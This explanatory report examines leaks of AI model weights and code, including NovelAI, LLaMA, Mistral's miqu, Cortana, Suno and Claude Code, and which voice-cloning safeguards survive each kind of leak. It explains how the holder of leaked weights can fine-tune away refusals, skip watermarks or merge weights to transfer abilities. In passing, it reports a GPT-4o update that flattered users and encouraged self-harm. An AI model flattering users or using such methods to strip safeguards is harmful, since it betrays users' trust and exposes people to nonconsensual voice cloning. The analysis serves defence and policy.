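# Leaks of AI models and voice-synthesis source code: how often they happen and what they mean for safeguards

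## What can leak, and which safeguards depend on control

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company runs the model and returns the results. A company can lose some of this control through a leak, which happens when a model, its code or its data reaches people the company did not authorise. A thief might copy files, an employee might publish the wrong folder, or someone with permission to hold a file might pass it on.

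After a leak, some of a company's safeguards still work and others fail at once, depending on which files got out and where each safeguard runs. This matters for voice cloning, which means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person. A voice-cloning vendor may require proof that the speaker agreed, block the voices of famous people and keep a record of who generated what. If these checks run on the vendor's servers, a copied file does not include them.

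### What an outsider can do with each part

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable code can run the model without the developer. Weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which can be quite small for a speech model. *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a speech model published by the French company Mistral AI, has about four billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, says a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough to run it. The largest language models need far more equipment, but a stolen voice model of this size could run on a high-end gaming computer.

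Using a model's weights requires a program that loads them, feeds in the text or audio and carries out the calculations. For common model designs this code is already public, so a thief may need only the weights. An unusual design gives the developer slightly more protection, since an outsider without the matching code would have to work out how the weights fit together.

Training code is the software used to produce a model's weights. It prepares the data, runs the training and measures progress, but it cannot run the model without the weights. An outsider who had only the code would have to find data and pay to train the model again. Leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts. Speech models can be much smaller, so that figure doesn't indicate what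 rebuilding one would cost.

Training code gives away know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who obtained two years of unpublished methods could reach the same level with an eighth of the computing power. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Studying the weights can also reveal some of those methods.

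Product code runs the rest of the service, including accounts, payments, the website, and often the filters and consent checks. It can't clone a voice, but an outsider can read it to learn how a check works and look for gaps. Leaked code can also expose a company's past conduct. Files from the AI music company Suno reportedly showed how it had collected millions of songs (Holt, 2026, *A hacker accessed Suno source code*). A single theft may include several kinds of code. The hackers who breached Mistral claimed to have programs for both training and running models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, though Mistral said its core code was not among them.

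A voice company's training data consists largely of recordings and transcripts. A leak of this data most directly harms the people in the recordings, because anyone can use a clear sample of their speech to clone their voice with another company's system. An outsider who also had the training code and enough computing power could train a similar but not identical model.

Passwords and keys may give an attacker access to everything else, even though they are not part of the model. A key is a string of characters that a program presents to prove it has permission. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack involving LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models. Attackers used a leaked key that nobody had revoked to steal credentials for the code-hosting site GitHub and publish a malicious software package.

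The most dangerous leak is therefore a complete set of weights together with the code that runs them. Training code makes the model easier to modify, and anyone who obtains a leaked key with broad enough permissions can use it to take both the weights and the code.

### How a voice-cloning system works

Voice cloning starts with a reference recording of the target person's speech. The model in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), Mistral's technical paper, accepts recordings of 3 to 30 seconds. The benefit of a longer sample varies by system. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness between clone and speaker was poor below two seconds, improved up to about four and then levelled off. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, reports a similarity score of 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds.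 With two minutes, that system produced mostly unintelligible speech. The cleanest 20 seconds of a recording also worked better than the first 20. A short video clip or voicemail greeting can hold enough speech for such systems, so a shortage of recordings protects few people who have spoken online.

A voice encoder then turns the recording into numbers that the model uses to reproduce the speaker's voice. Voxtral's encoder divides the audio into 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with 37 whole numbers. One number mainly represents the content of the speech, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. The encoder reduces a three-second recording from 72,000 audio samples to about 1,400 numbers.

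The speech generator receives these numbers together with the text that the clone should speak. For each frame, a language model picks the content number based on the reference, the text and the speech so far. A smaller network then fills in the 36 sound values, starting from random noise and improving it in eight steps with the rule x(t + 1/8) = x(t) + v(t)/8. Here x is the 36 values, t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the network's estimate, recalculated at each step, of the direction in which the values should move. This process repeats until the language model outputs an end-of-speech signal. A decoder then converts the finished frames into a sound wave.

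A voice can also be cloned without a separate encoder by fine-tuning the generator, which means continuing to train it on recordings of the target person. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods and found that fine-tuning produced slightly more natural speech and a slightly closer likeness, but took more time and memory. Someone with leaked weights can attempt either method, while a customer of a hosted service can use only those the vendor offers.

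### Where each safeguard runs

Most of a voice vendor's protections run on its servers. According to *Safety*, a page by the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, the company vets customers at sign-up, blocks the cloning of celebrity and other high-risk voices, and monitors use with software and human reviewers. It bans persistent or serious offenders and has described a system for tracing generated audio back to the account that made it. These tools can work together. Murphy, Metz and Bergen reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (2024) that the company banned an account after a fake recording of President Joe Biden urged people not to vote in New Hampshire.

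A consent check also depends on the vendor's computers. For its personal voice service, Microsoft requires a recorded statement in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create and use a copy of their voice. The statement is also used to confirm that the person giving consent is the person in the other recordings, and Microsoft's *Limited Access* terms for custom voices allow the company to compare the voices with speaker-recognition software. Without this comparison, a customer could submit a stranger's recordings with a consent statement in the customer's own voice.

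These measures work only when a request passes through the vendor's systems. Someone who runs a leaked copy has no account to suspend and leaves no entry in the vendor's logs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the same point about AI models in general: a host can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards or shut the model down, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Terms of use have a similar limit. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* applies to everyone who uses the company's services, including through another firm's product. Someone running a stolen copy isn't using those services, so the company would have to go to court instead.

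Some safeguards are built into the weights, so a leaked copy includes them. Language models learn during training to refuse certain requests, and speech models can learn something comparable. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) describes a way to train a speech model to stop imitating particular people. But someone who holds the weights can continue training the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous. Separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are weaker still, because a user with the files can leave them out.

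Leaving a component out of a release can also limit what outsiders can do with a model. Mistral published weights for Voxtral without the voice encoder, which is needed to clone a voice from a recording. The published version can still speak in its preset voices, but vLLM warns that supplying a reference recording will cause an error. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* adds that custom voices are available only through Mistral's own platform. A model that merely refuses to clone voices still has the ability, which someone could recover. To clone a voice from a recording with the published Voxtral files, an outsider would need to obtain the encoder, build a replacement or find another route.

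Research on language models gives some reason to expect that leaving out what an attacker would need protects better than adding safeguards later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful examples before training can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards. But that evidence concerns knowledge missing from the training data, and a missing encoder may be easier to replace.

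The remaining safeguards apply to the output. A watermark is an inaudible signal in generated audio that lets software recognise the audio as synthetic. If a separate program adds the signal after the decoder has finished, anyone running a leaked copy can skip that program. If the decoder has learned to produce the signal as part of the sound, removing it takes more work, such as retraining or replacing the decoder. A person can also try to damage a watermark by editing the finished audio, without access to the model. Even a watermark that survives does not prevent misuse, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that it is valuable because it makes the source of a recording harder to hide.

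Detection software checks a recording for signs that a machine made it, whether or not the recording has a watermark. ElevenLabs offers a public classifier that estimates whether a clip came from its tools. People can run such software wherever a recording turns up, so a leak cannot disable it, but it may miss some fakes and can catch them only after they are made.

These differences determine what each kind of leak does to each safeguard, before any question of how well the safeguard worked in the first place:

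| Safeguard | Full weights and running code | Weights without the voice encoder | Source code alone | A customer's password or key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, logs and suspension | Gone | Gone | Still work | Still work, but record the customer's name |
| Consent check and blocked voices | Gone | Gone | Still work; the holder can look for gaps | Still work for new voices; the intruder may use voices already on the account |
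| Refusals learned in training | Removable by further training | Removable by further training | Still work | Still work |
| Missing voice encoder | Not applicable | Stops cloning from a recording until someone supplies an encoder | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Watermark from a separate program | The holder can skip it | The holder can skip it | Still works; the code may show how to remove it | Still works |
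| Watermark learned by the decoder | Removable by changing the decoder | Removable by changing the decoder | Still works | Still works |
| Detection by other people | Can still run | Can still run | Can still run | Can still run |

An outsider who has only the source code has no model to run, and the vendor's service is unaffected. Someone with a customer's key can do only what that customer can. An administrator's key could be much more damaging because it might let an intruder turn off the checks or copy the weights.

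### How leaks differ from similar events

An intruder who uses a model on the developer's servers without copying it has gained unauthorised access. The developer can end this by closing the account or changing the key, but has no equivalent way to stop the model's use once the weights are on someone else's computer.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. As with a leak, strangers hold the files and can remove the safeguards. But the developer chose to publish, and could test the model or hold back part of it first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights may come with no such precautions, and that closed models are on average more capable than open ones. Some developers use a gated release, giving the weights only to approved applicants who accept certain terms. A gated release becomes a leak if an applicant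 breaks the terms by passing the files on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA language model in 2023.

A developer may also publish a model and then withdraw it, as Microsoft did with its speech model VibeVoice. Removing the files from a hosting site deters casual users, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In 2025 the company reversed an update to GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

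Distillation copies some of a model's ability without any stolen files. A developer sends a large number of requests to another company's model and trains a new model on the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale. CyberScoop reports that three US security agencies have made a similar accusation, describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the copied abilities may not hold up as companies get better at detecting the practice. A rival could try the same thing with a voice-cloning service by generating many hours of speech through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the recordings. The vendor's account checks and usage limits could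 still stop this, because every request would have to pass through the vendor's servers.

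## Whole models made public: NovelAI in 2022 and LLaMA in 2023

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repository of NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and pictures, and its image model soon spread online. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given only to approved researchers. Neither model produced speech, but a voice model's weights are the same kind of file, and people can copy, alter and share them in the same ways.

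### The NovelAI breach

The US company Anlatan, which owns NovelAI, launched the service's image generator on 3 October 2022. Anlatan had started from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose developers had published its weights that August, and trained it further on anime pictures from the image-sharing site Danbooru. Three days after the launch, NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had broken into Anlatan's GitHub repository and that source code had leaked. The company did not explain how the intruder got in. Analytics India Magazine blamed an unspecified "exploit on GitHub" and reported that a user of the anonymous message board 4chan had extracted the model.

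The announcement concerned source code, but the weights leaked too. In a takedown notice to GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code". It said this was the second time it had caught the same person. The user's page linked to downloads of the leaked software and contained a copy of "hydra", which was part of the system that ran the NovelAI service and which Anlatan kept in a private repository.

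Outsiders therefore had both the weights and much of the code around them. They could probably have run the model with the weights alone, because it was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, and programs for running Stable Diffusion were already public. NovelAI had also publicly explained its modifications in October 2022, including its choice to take the text-reading component's output from the second-to-last layer instead of the last.

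After the leak, NovelAI found some of its code in a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion. It accused the program's developer, known as automatic1111, of theft. According to Analytics India Magazine, the developer's code was open source and older than NovelAI's, but the Stable Diffusion team still distanced itself from the developer. After a leak, it can be hard to tell whether similar code in two programs was stolen or came from the same public source.

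### How NovelAI's weights passed into other models

Hobbyists soon began merging NovelAI's model with their own, a technique that combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method replaces each pair of corresponding weights, a and b, with their weighted average, (1 − w) × a + w × b, where w is the second model's share. Merging requires no training or data, but the models need to have the same structure, and the results are usually better if they also share an ancestor. NovelAI's model suited merging because it and many hobby models descended from Stable Diffusion.

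*OrangeMixs*, a collection of merged image models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes the recipe for each one. The main model, AbyssOrangeMix3, relies on a second kind of merge:

new model = A + w × (B − C)

Here A is an earlier merged model, B is NovelAI's full model, and C is a NovelAI version limited to non-sexual images. Subtracting C from B leaves roughly what the sexual images contributed to the full model. The recipe adds this difference to A at half strength in most parts of the network, leaving out parts that had spoiled faces and bodies in earlier attempts. A further step does the same with a version of NovelAI's model that someone fine-tuned on more explicit pictures. In effect, the collection's creator used the leaked weights to move one ability from NovelAI's model into another.

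The creator acknowledged that many merged models contain NovelAI weights and that these were "also a leak". The collection still has a standard open licence that lets people redistribute the models and use them commercially, within certain limits. Someone who reads only the licence would not learn that part of the model came from a break-in.

Each new merge dilutes the earlier ingredients. A later model in the collection, AOM3B4, descends from AbyssOrangeMix3 through two intermediate models, AOM3A1B and AOM3B2. The creator made AOM3B2 by mixing AOM3A1B with another model, which had a weight of 0.4, and then made AOM3B4 by combining AOM3B2 with two more models at 0.3 each. If both steps were ordinary weighted averages, AOM3A1B makes up 0.6 × 0.4, or about a quarter, of AOM3B4. The creator noticed that old ingredients seemed to "gradually fade away" and in November 2023 added NovelAI's weights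 again to two versions of a newer model.

Sogni, a paid image-generation service, was still offering one of these descendants, AOM3B4, in July 2026, nearly four years after the breach. NovelAI stayed in business, and its guide *Image Generation Models* describes later versions, V3 and V4. In August 2024 NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model, apparently the one that had leaked, for research and personal use.

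### LLaMA's gated release and leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Anyone could download the code for running it, but Meta granted access to the weights case by case. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply, and had to accept a licence that barred commercial use. Meta hoped wider access would help researchers study problems such as bias, toxic output and misinformation.

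On 3 March a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so no central server has to hold it. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, had compared the leaked files with an official copy and found they matched. Meta would not tell the outlet where the leak had come from. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

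On the day the torrent appeared, a user proposed adding its link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. The next day, another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and the site did so. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a repository containing a script that downloaded LLaMA from elsewhere, and GitHub took the repository down within a day. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, which excerpts a Vice report, adds that Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers.

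LLaMA had few safeguards beyond its application process and licence. Meta had trained it to continue a piece of text, and had not fine-tuned it to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. The torrent bypassed the application process and made the licence much harder to enforce.

### Cheaper hardware and cheap derivatives

At first, the need for expensive equipment limited who could use the leaked model. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware capable of running the largest version. The 13-billion-weight version, however, could run on a single professional graphics card that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. Meta said it outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on many tests.

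On 10 March, two days after The Verge's article, the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA on computers without a powerful graphics card. Programs like this save memory through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte shrinks the smallest LLaMA from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop, but makes its answers slightly worse.

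Turning LLaMA into a chatbot was also cheap. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, which they had fine-tuned from the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. They spent less than $500 on having an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples, and less than $100 on three hours of training. Stanford took Alpaca offline on 21 March because of hosting costs and safety concerns, but left its code available. On 30 March a team from several universities announced Vicuna, made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. That training cost about $300. These sums were small because Meta had already paid for the initial training, on a trillion or more words and word fragments.

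University groups could apply to Meta for the weights, so Alpaca and Vicuna might well have existed without the leak, but the leak made it easier for other people to use them. To comply with Meta's licence, the Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to their own copy of LLaMA, and a leaked copy worked as well as an official one.

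### The Mistral model known as "miqu"

Another language model, Miqu-1-70B, leaked in January 2024, this time through a customer. Someone uploaded it to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. In early tests by enthusiasts, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one test, only GPT-4 did better. Some users suspected that Mistral had released the model on purpose, because the company often published new models with little or no announcement.

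On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave another explanation in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said miqu was an old model that Mistral had built quickly from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers. Its main training had finished in September 2023, about four months before the leak.

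Mensch added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. This kind of watermark is a hidden pattern in the model itself, unlike the audio watermarks that mark generated speech. A developer can give each customer a copy with a different pattern and later work out whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had found the source this way, and the watermark could not stop anyone from running the model.

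Mensch's public response was relaxed. He appears to have replied to the upload by proposing an edit, titled *Might consider attribution*, to the model's page. Some users there celebrated, and one asked him to release the full version. Another was furious, calling the model stolen and arguing that leaks like this discourage people from contributing to open-source software.

### Why nobody could recall the copies

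Large websites often remove leaked files when the developer asks. Hugging Face and GitHub granted Meta's requests within days. But a torrent has no single host to contact, and people who have already downloaded the files keep their copies, as happened with Microsoft's VibeVoice.

Finding every copy takes work, even on a cooperative website. GitHub treats each copy of a repository as a separate repository, so Anlatan had to list 23 copies in its November notice. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names and the other seven used "ImageAI", so a search for "NovelAI" alone could have missed those seven.

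Altered models are harder still to find. A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. *OrangeMixs* lists the hashes of the NovelAI files used in its merges, and a website could use these to block the originals. But changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so this check will not catch a model that has been merged, quantised or fine-tuned.

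An investigator could instead compare the models' weights. Light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values, so a model derived from a leaked one can still closely resemble it. Repeated merging with other models weakens this evidence, especially if those models were built from the same public model. NovelAI's model already resembled every other model built from Stable Diffusion before anyone merged it. The investigator also needs the suspect file, which is not available if a company runs the model on its own servers or a criminal keeps it on a private computer.

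A leaked commercial voice model might be harder to merge, because there may be no public model with the same structure. People could still fine-tune it and share the result, since fine-tuning does not require a second model.

### Predictions of harm and what followed

The LLaMA leak intensified an existing dispute over whether developers should publish powerful models. The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", the latter being messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta with similar concerns about spam, fraud and harassment. They feared that such abuse would become easier with a capable model whose use no company monitored.

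Others expected more good than harm. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open systems would prevent a few companies from monopolising the technology. Supporters of openness also argued that wide testing was the way to find weaknesses and develop protections. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students cheating with ChatGPT or websites publishing poor AI-written articles, because those involved did not intend to cause harm.

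Biderman worried instead that breaking the terms of a release made in good faith would damage trust between companies and researchers, and make future releases less likely. But in July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed many commercial uses, and it continued to publish new versions until Llama 4 in April 2025.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major spam, fraud or harassment campaign to the leaked LLaMA files. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because people usually cannot tell which model produced an AI-written message. In 2024 there were reports that Chinese military researchers had built a tool using a Llama model, a use that Meta said its licence did not allow. But by then Meta was giving away newer versions, so the researchers did not need the 2023 leak.

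The evidence of harm from image models is more direct, although that harm is also hard to attribute to a leak. Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan shortly before its planned release in August 2022, and users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. This harmed real people, but the official release later that month would have given the same users the same model.

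The recipes in *OrangeMixs* show that people used NovelAI's leaked weights to produce sexual images, but not whether those images depicted real people. Civitai, a site that hosts community-made image models, ran on computing power supplied by a company called OctoML. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quotes internal OctoML messages warning that some images generated on Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai hosted a copy of AbyssOrangeMix3 among many other models, but the reporting did not connect these images to NovelAI's weights.

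The benefits are easier to document. Developers extended llama.cpp to many other models, and its file format became a common way to share them. Safety research also benefited somewhat. In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used Vicuna to find strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial systems, including ChatGPT, which exposed a weakness that companies then had to address. But academics could also get the LLaMA weights needed for that study by applying to Meta.

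The leak's own effect on access to language models was probably greatest in the four and a half months before Llama 2 came out, though other developers were also catching up during that time. In April 2023 Together AI began publishing RedPajama, a reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, so that others could train similar models without using Meta's weights.

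## Source code without the model: Cortana, Suno and Claude Code

Anlatan lost both its model and its code in 2022, but some other companies have lost only source code. In March 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ posted code for Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana. In November 2025 an intruder took code from Suno, whose service generates songs with singing. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code for Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software.

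Nobody reported leaked model weights in these three cases, so the safeguards on the companies' servers kept working. The leaks still did different kinds of damage.

### The Cortana code

Lapsus$ stole data from large companies and often demanded money not to publish it. Before Microsoft, it had attacked Nvidia, Samsung and the online marketplace Mercado Libre, according to Entrepreneur. It shared about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft's code on the messaging app Telegram and said it had about 45% of the code for Cortana. Outsiders could not check that percentage without knowing the total amount of Cortana code.

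Microsoft said the hackers had taken over a single account with limited access, and that the incident involved no customer code or data. It did not explain exactly how they got the account, but said that with other victims, Lapsus$ had bought stolen passwords, paid employees to approve its logins, taken over people's phone numbers and called help desks pretending to be staff. Microsoft was already investigating the account when the group boasted about the break-in. The boast prompted the company to step in sooner and interrupt the theft, which may be why the group had only part of the code.

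A thief could not have set up a rival version of Cortana with only part of its code, because the assistant also relied on models and data on Microsoft's servers to understand speech and answer it. Microsoft dropped the Cortana app from Windows in 2023, so any commercial value the code had did not last long.

### Does code need to be secret?

Microsoft played down the theft, writing that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure" and that seeing the code does not increase the risk.

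An old rule in cryptography, set out by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Much of the internet runs on open-source programs such as Linux, whose code anyone can read, including attackers.

The same rule can apply to a voice vendor's consent check. If the check is well designed, reading its code gives an attacker only modest help. If the vendor uses speaker-recognition software, as Microsoft's terms allow, the code shows how the check measures similarity and what score is needed to pass. The attacker still needs the right person's consent, or a fake good enough to pass, and the vendor can block an account after a few failed attempts.

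Microsoft's claim that seeing the code adds no risk at all is harder to defend. It is wrong if the code contains working passwords or keys, which many companies leave in their code by mistake. By Microsoft's own account, Lapsus$ searched public code repositories for exposed credentials, and searched its victims' private repositories for more once it was inside. The hackers behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign also looked for credentials when they got into Microsoft's repositories in 2020. Microsoft said afterwards that it forbids keys in code and uses automated tools to enforce this. Its claim about the Lapsus$ theft therefore depends on whether those tools had caught every working key in the stolen files.

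The files Lapsus$ stole from Nvidia also included two certificates, which companies use to sign programs so that a computer can tell who made them. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some software signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The security company Check Point reported in March 2022 that Lapsus$ was using stolen source code to make malware look trustworthy, according to a listing in Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups.

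Some safeguards work only as long as users don't know about them. Claude Code once contained a hidden mechanism for spotting people who connected through Chinese proxy servers, which relay internet traffic, or had links to Chinese AI labs. Anthropic confirmed this in July 2026 and called it an experiment to counter abuse and distillation, according to PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (2026). The company withdrew the mechanism once it became public. According to Hale's *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), China accused Claude Code of spying on businesses and tracking users' locations, while Anthropic defended the practice as necessary for security. The discovery may have been unrelated to the March leak, because Claude Code runs on customers' computers, where they can inspect it at any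 time.

A user who knows such a rule can change their behaviour to avoid it. Banks and email providers keep their rules for detecting fraud and spam secret for the same reason. This would be a risk for a voice-cloning vendor if, for example, its code listed the patterns of use that trigger an account review.

Attackers can also search leaked code for programming mistakes. Open-source projects face the same problem, but many of their readers report the mistakes they find. People who download stolen code have less reason to tell its owner. The search has also become easier since 2022. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that by March 2026 Anthropic was saying its Opus models could find previously unknown security flaws on their own. Microsoft's claim would be harder to defend if someone stole the same code today.

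A company can repair much of this damage. It can replace a leaked key within minutes of learning about the leak. A new detection rule takes longer to design, and the company has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Each of these repairs works from then on, but a developer has no such remedy for stolen weights.

### The Suno breach

404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* made the Suno breach public on 15 July 2026, almost eight months after it happened. A hacker had given the outlet some of Suno's source code and said they had also accessed customer records.

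The hacker said they got in by infecting a Suno employee with Shai-Hulud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-spreading malware, that hides in packages of free code that developers install. It collects their logins for GitHub and cloud services, then uses some of those logins to infect other packages. The hacker claimed to have had no particular motive, saying "I like to hack anything and everything."

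Suno said it had discovered the incident in November 2025 and contained it quickly. It said the breach mainly involved code it no longer used and exposed no sensitive personal information. The company had concluded that privacy law did not require it to notify customers individually.

Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public database of breaches, lists more than 55 million customer email addresses, along with phone numbers for people who had signed up with one. It also lists tens of thousands of payment records with names, addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. Suno said it has no access to full card numbers, which is consistent with these records. But many customers would probably consider their name, address and purchases sensitive. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that customers had brought two class actions by the end of July,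 one of which accuses Suno of storing the data negligently or recklessly.

### What Suno's code listed

The code appeared to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in one file gave the size of each collection of audio that Suno had put together:

| Name in the code | Apparent source | Hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock music library | 62,117 |
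| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform | 3,726 |
| freesound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet music site | 103 |

These add up to about 382,000 hours, or nearly 44 years of continuous audio, although some collections may overlap. About 70% of the total seems to come from YouTube. Another file lists 2,013,545 clips in the youtube_music collection. If that count and the collection's hours cover the same files, the average clip lasted 3.4 minutes, about as long as a typical song.

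Suno also sought recordings of voices. Its code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get singing without instruments. Music Business Worldwide reports that the code also used a directory called PodcastIndex to find about 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes each, and tried to download about a million hours of them. That would be more than twice as much audio as all the music collections combined, and most podcasts consist of people talking. It is unclear how many podcasts Suno obtained or what it did with them.

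A competitor would still have to gather the audio, so the list would mainly save some time in deciding where to look.

### Old code in a current court case

Suno said the code was outdated, which would make it less useful to someone looking for weaknesses in the current service. Old code can still be very useful in a copyright case, because the dispute is about how the company collected its training data years ago.

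Universal Music Group and Sony Music are suing Suno for training on their recordings without permission. Suno argues that this was fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without a licence. The labels also accuse Suno of "stream ripping", or getting around YouTube's protections to save its streams as files. Suno's fair-use defence covers the copying but not the claim that it got around those protections, so evidence of how it downloaded the music matters as well as evidence of what it downloaded.

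The labels already had better evidence of this than the leak, though. Suno told them in May 2025, six months before the hack, that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that their August 2026 complaint cites Suno's answers to their questions as its source for the claims about those tools. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports that on 1 September Suno formally admitted in court to using one of them, YT-DLP.

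The labels had also identified tens of thousands more of their recordings in Suno's training data by May 2026, two months before the leak became public. The judge refused to add these to the existing case, so the labels brought a second one over 60,202 recordings. Suno repeated its YouTube admission in the second case on 20 October but denied breaking the law, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). At $150,000 per work, the maximum the labels are seeking in the first case, damages for those recordings would total about $9 billion.

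The leak may help other companies more, since they had not seen what Suno gave the labels. Deezer and Pond5 both charge for access, yet Suno had told the court that its data collection respected paywalls. 404 Media could not tell from the files how Suno had obtained music from either service, so the leak does not prove that Suno misled the court.

Jamendo sued Suno on 29 June, two weeks before the leak became public. It says Suno trained on a set of roughly 55,600 tracks that Jamendo had licensed only for non-commercial academic use. The leaked code lists 3,726 hours under Jamendo's name. That averages about four minutes for each of the 55,600 tracks, which fits Jamendo's account well.

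The code also suggests that Suno used proxies from the company Bright Data to collect songs from YouTube. In October 2026 the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, alleging that Suno had scraped music with Bright Data's tools, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Reservoir could have learned this from coverage of the leak, although its complaint also draws on Suno's statements in court.

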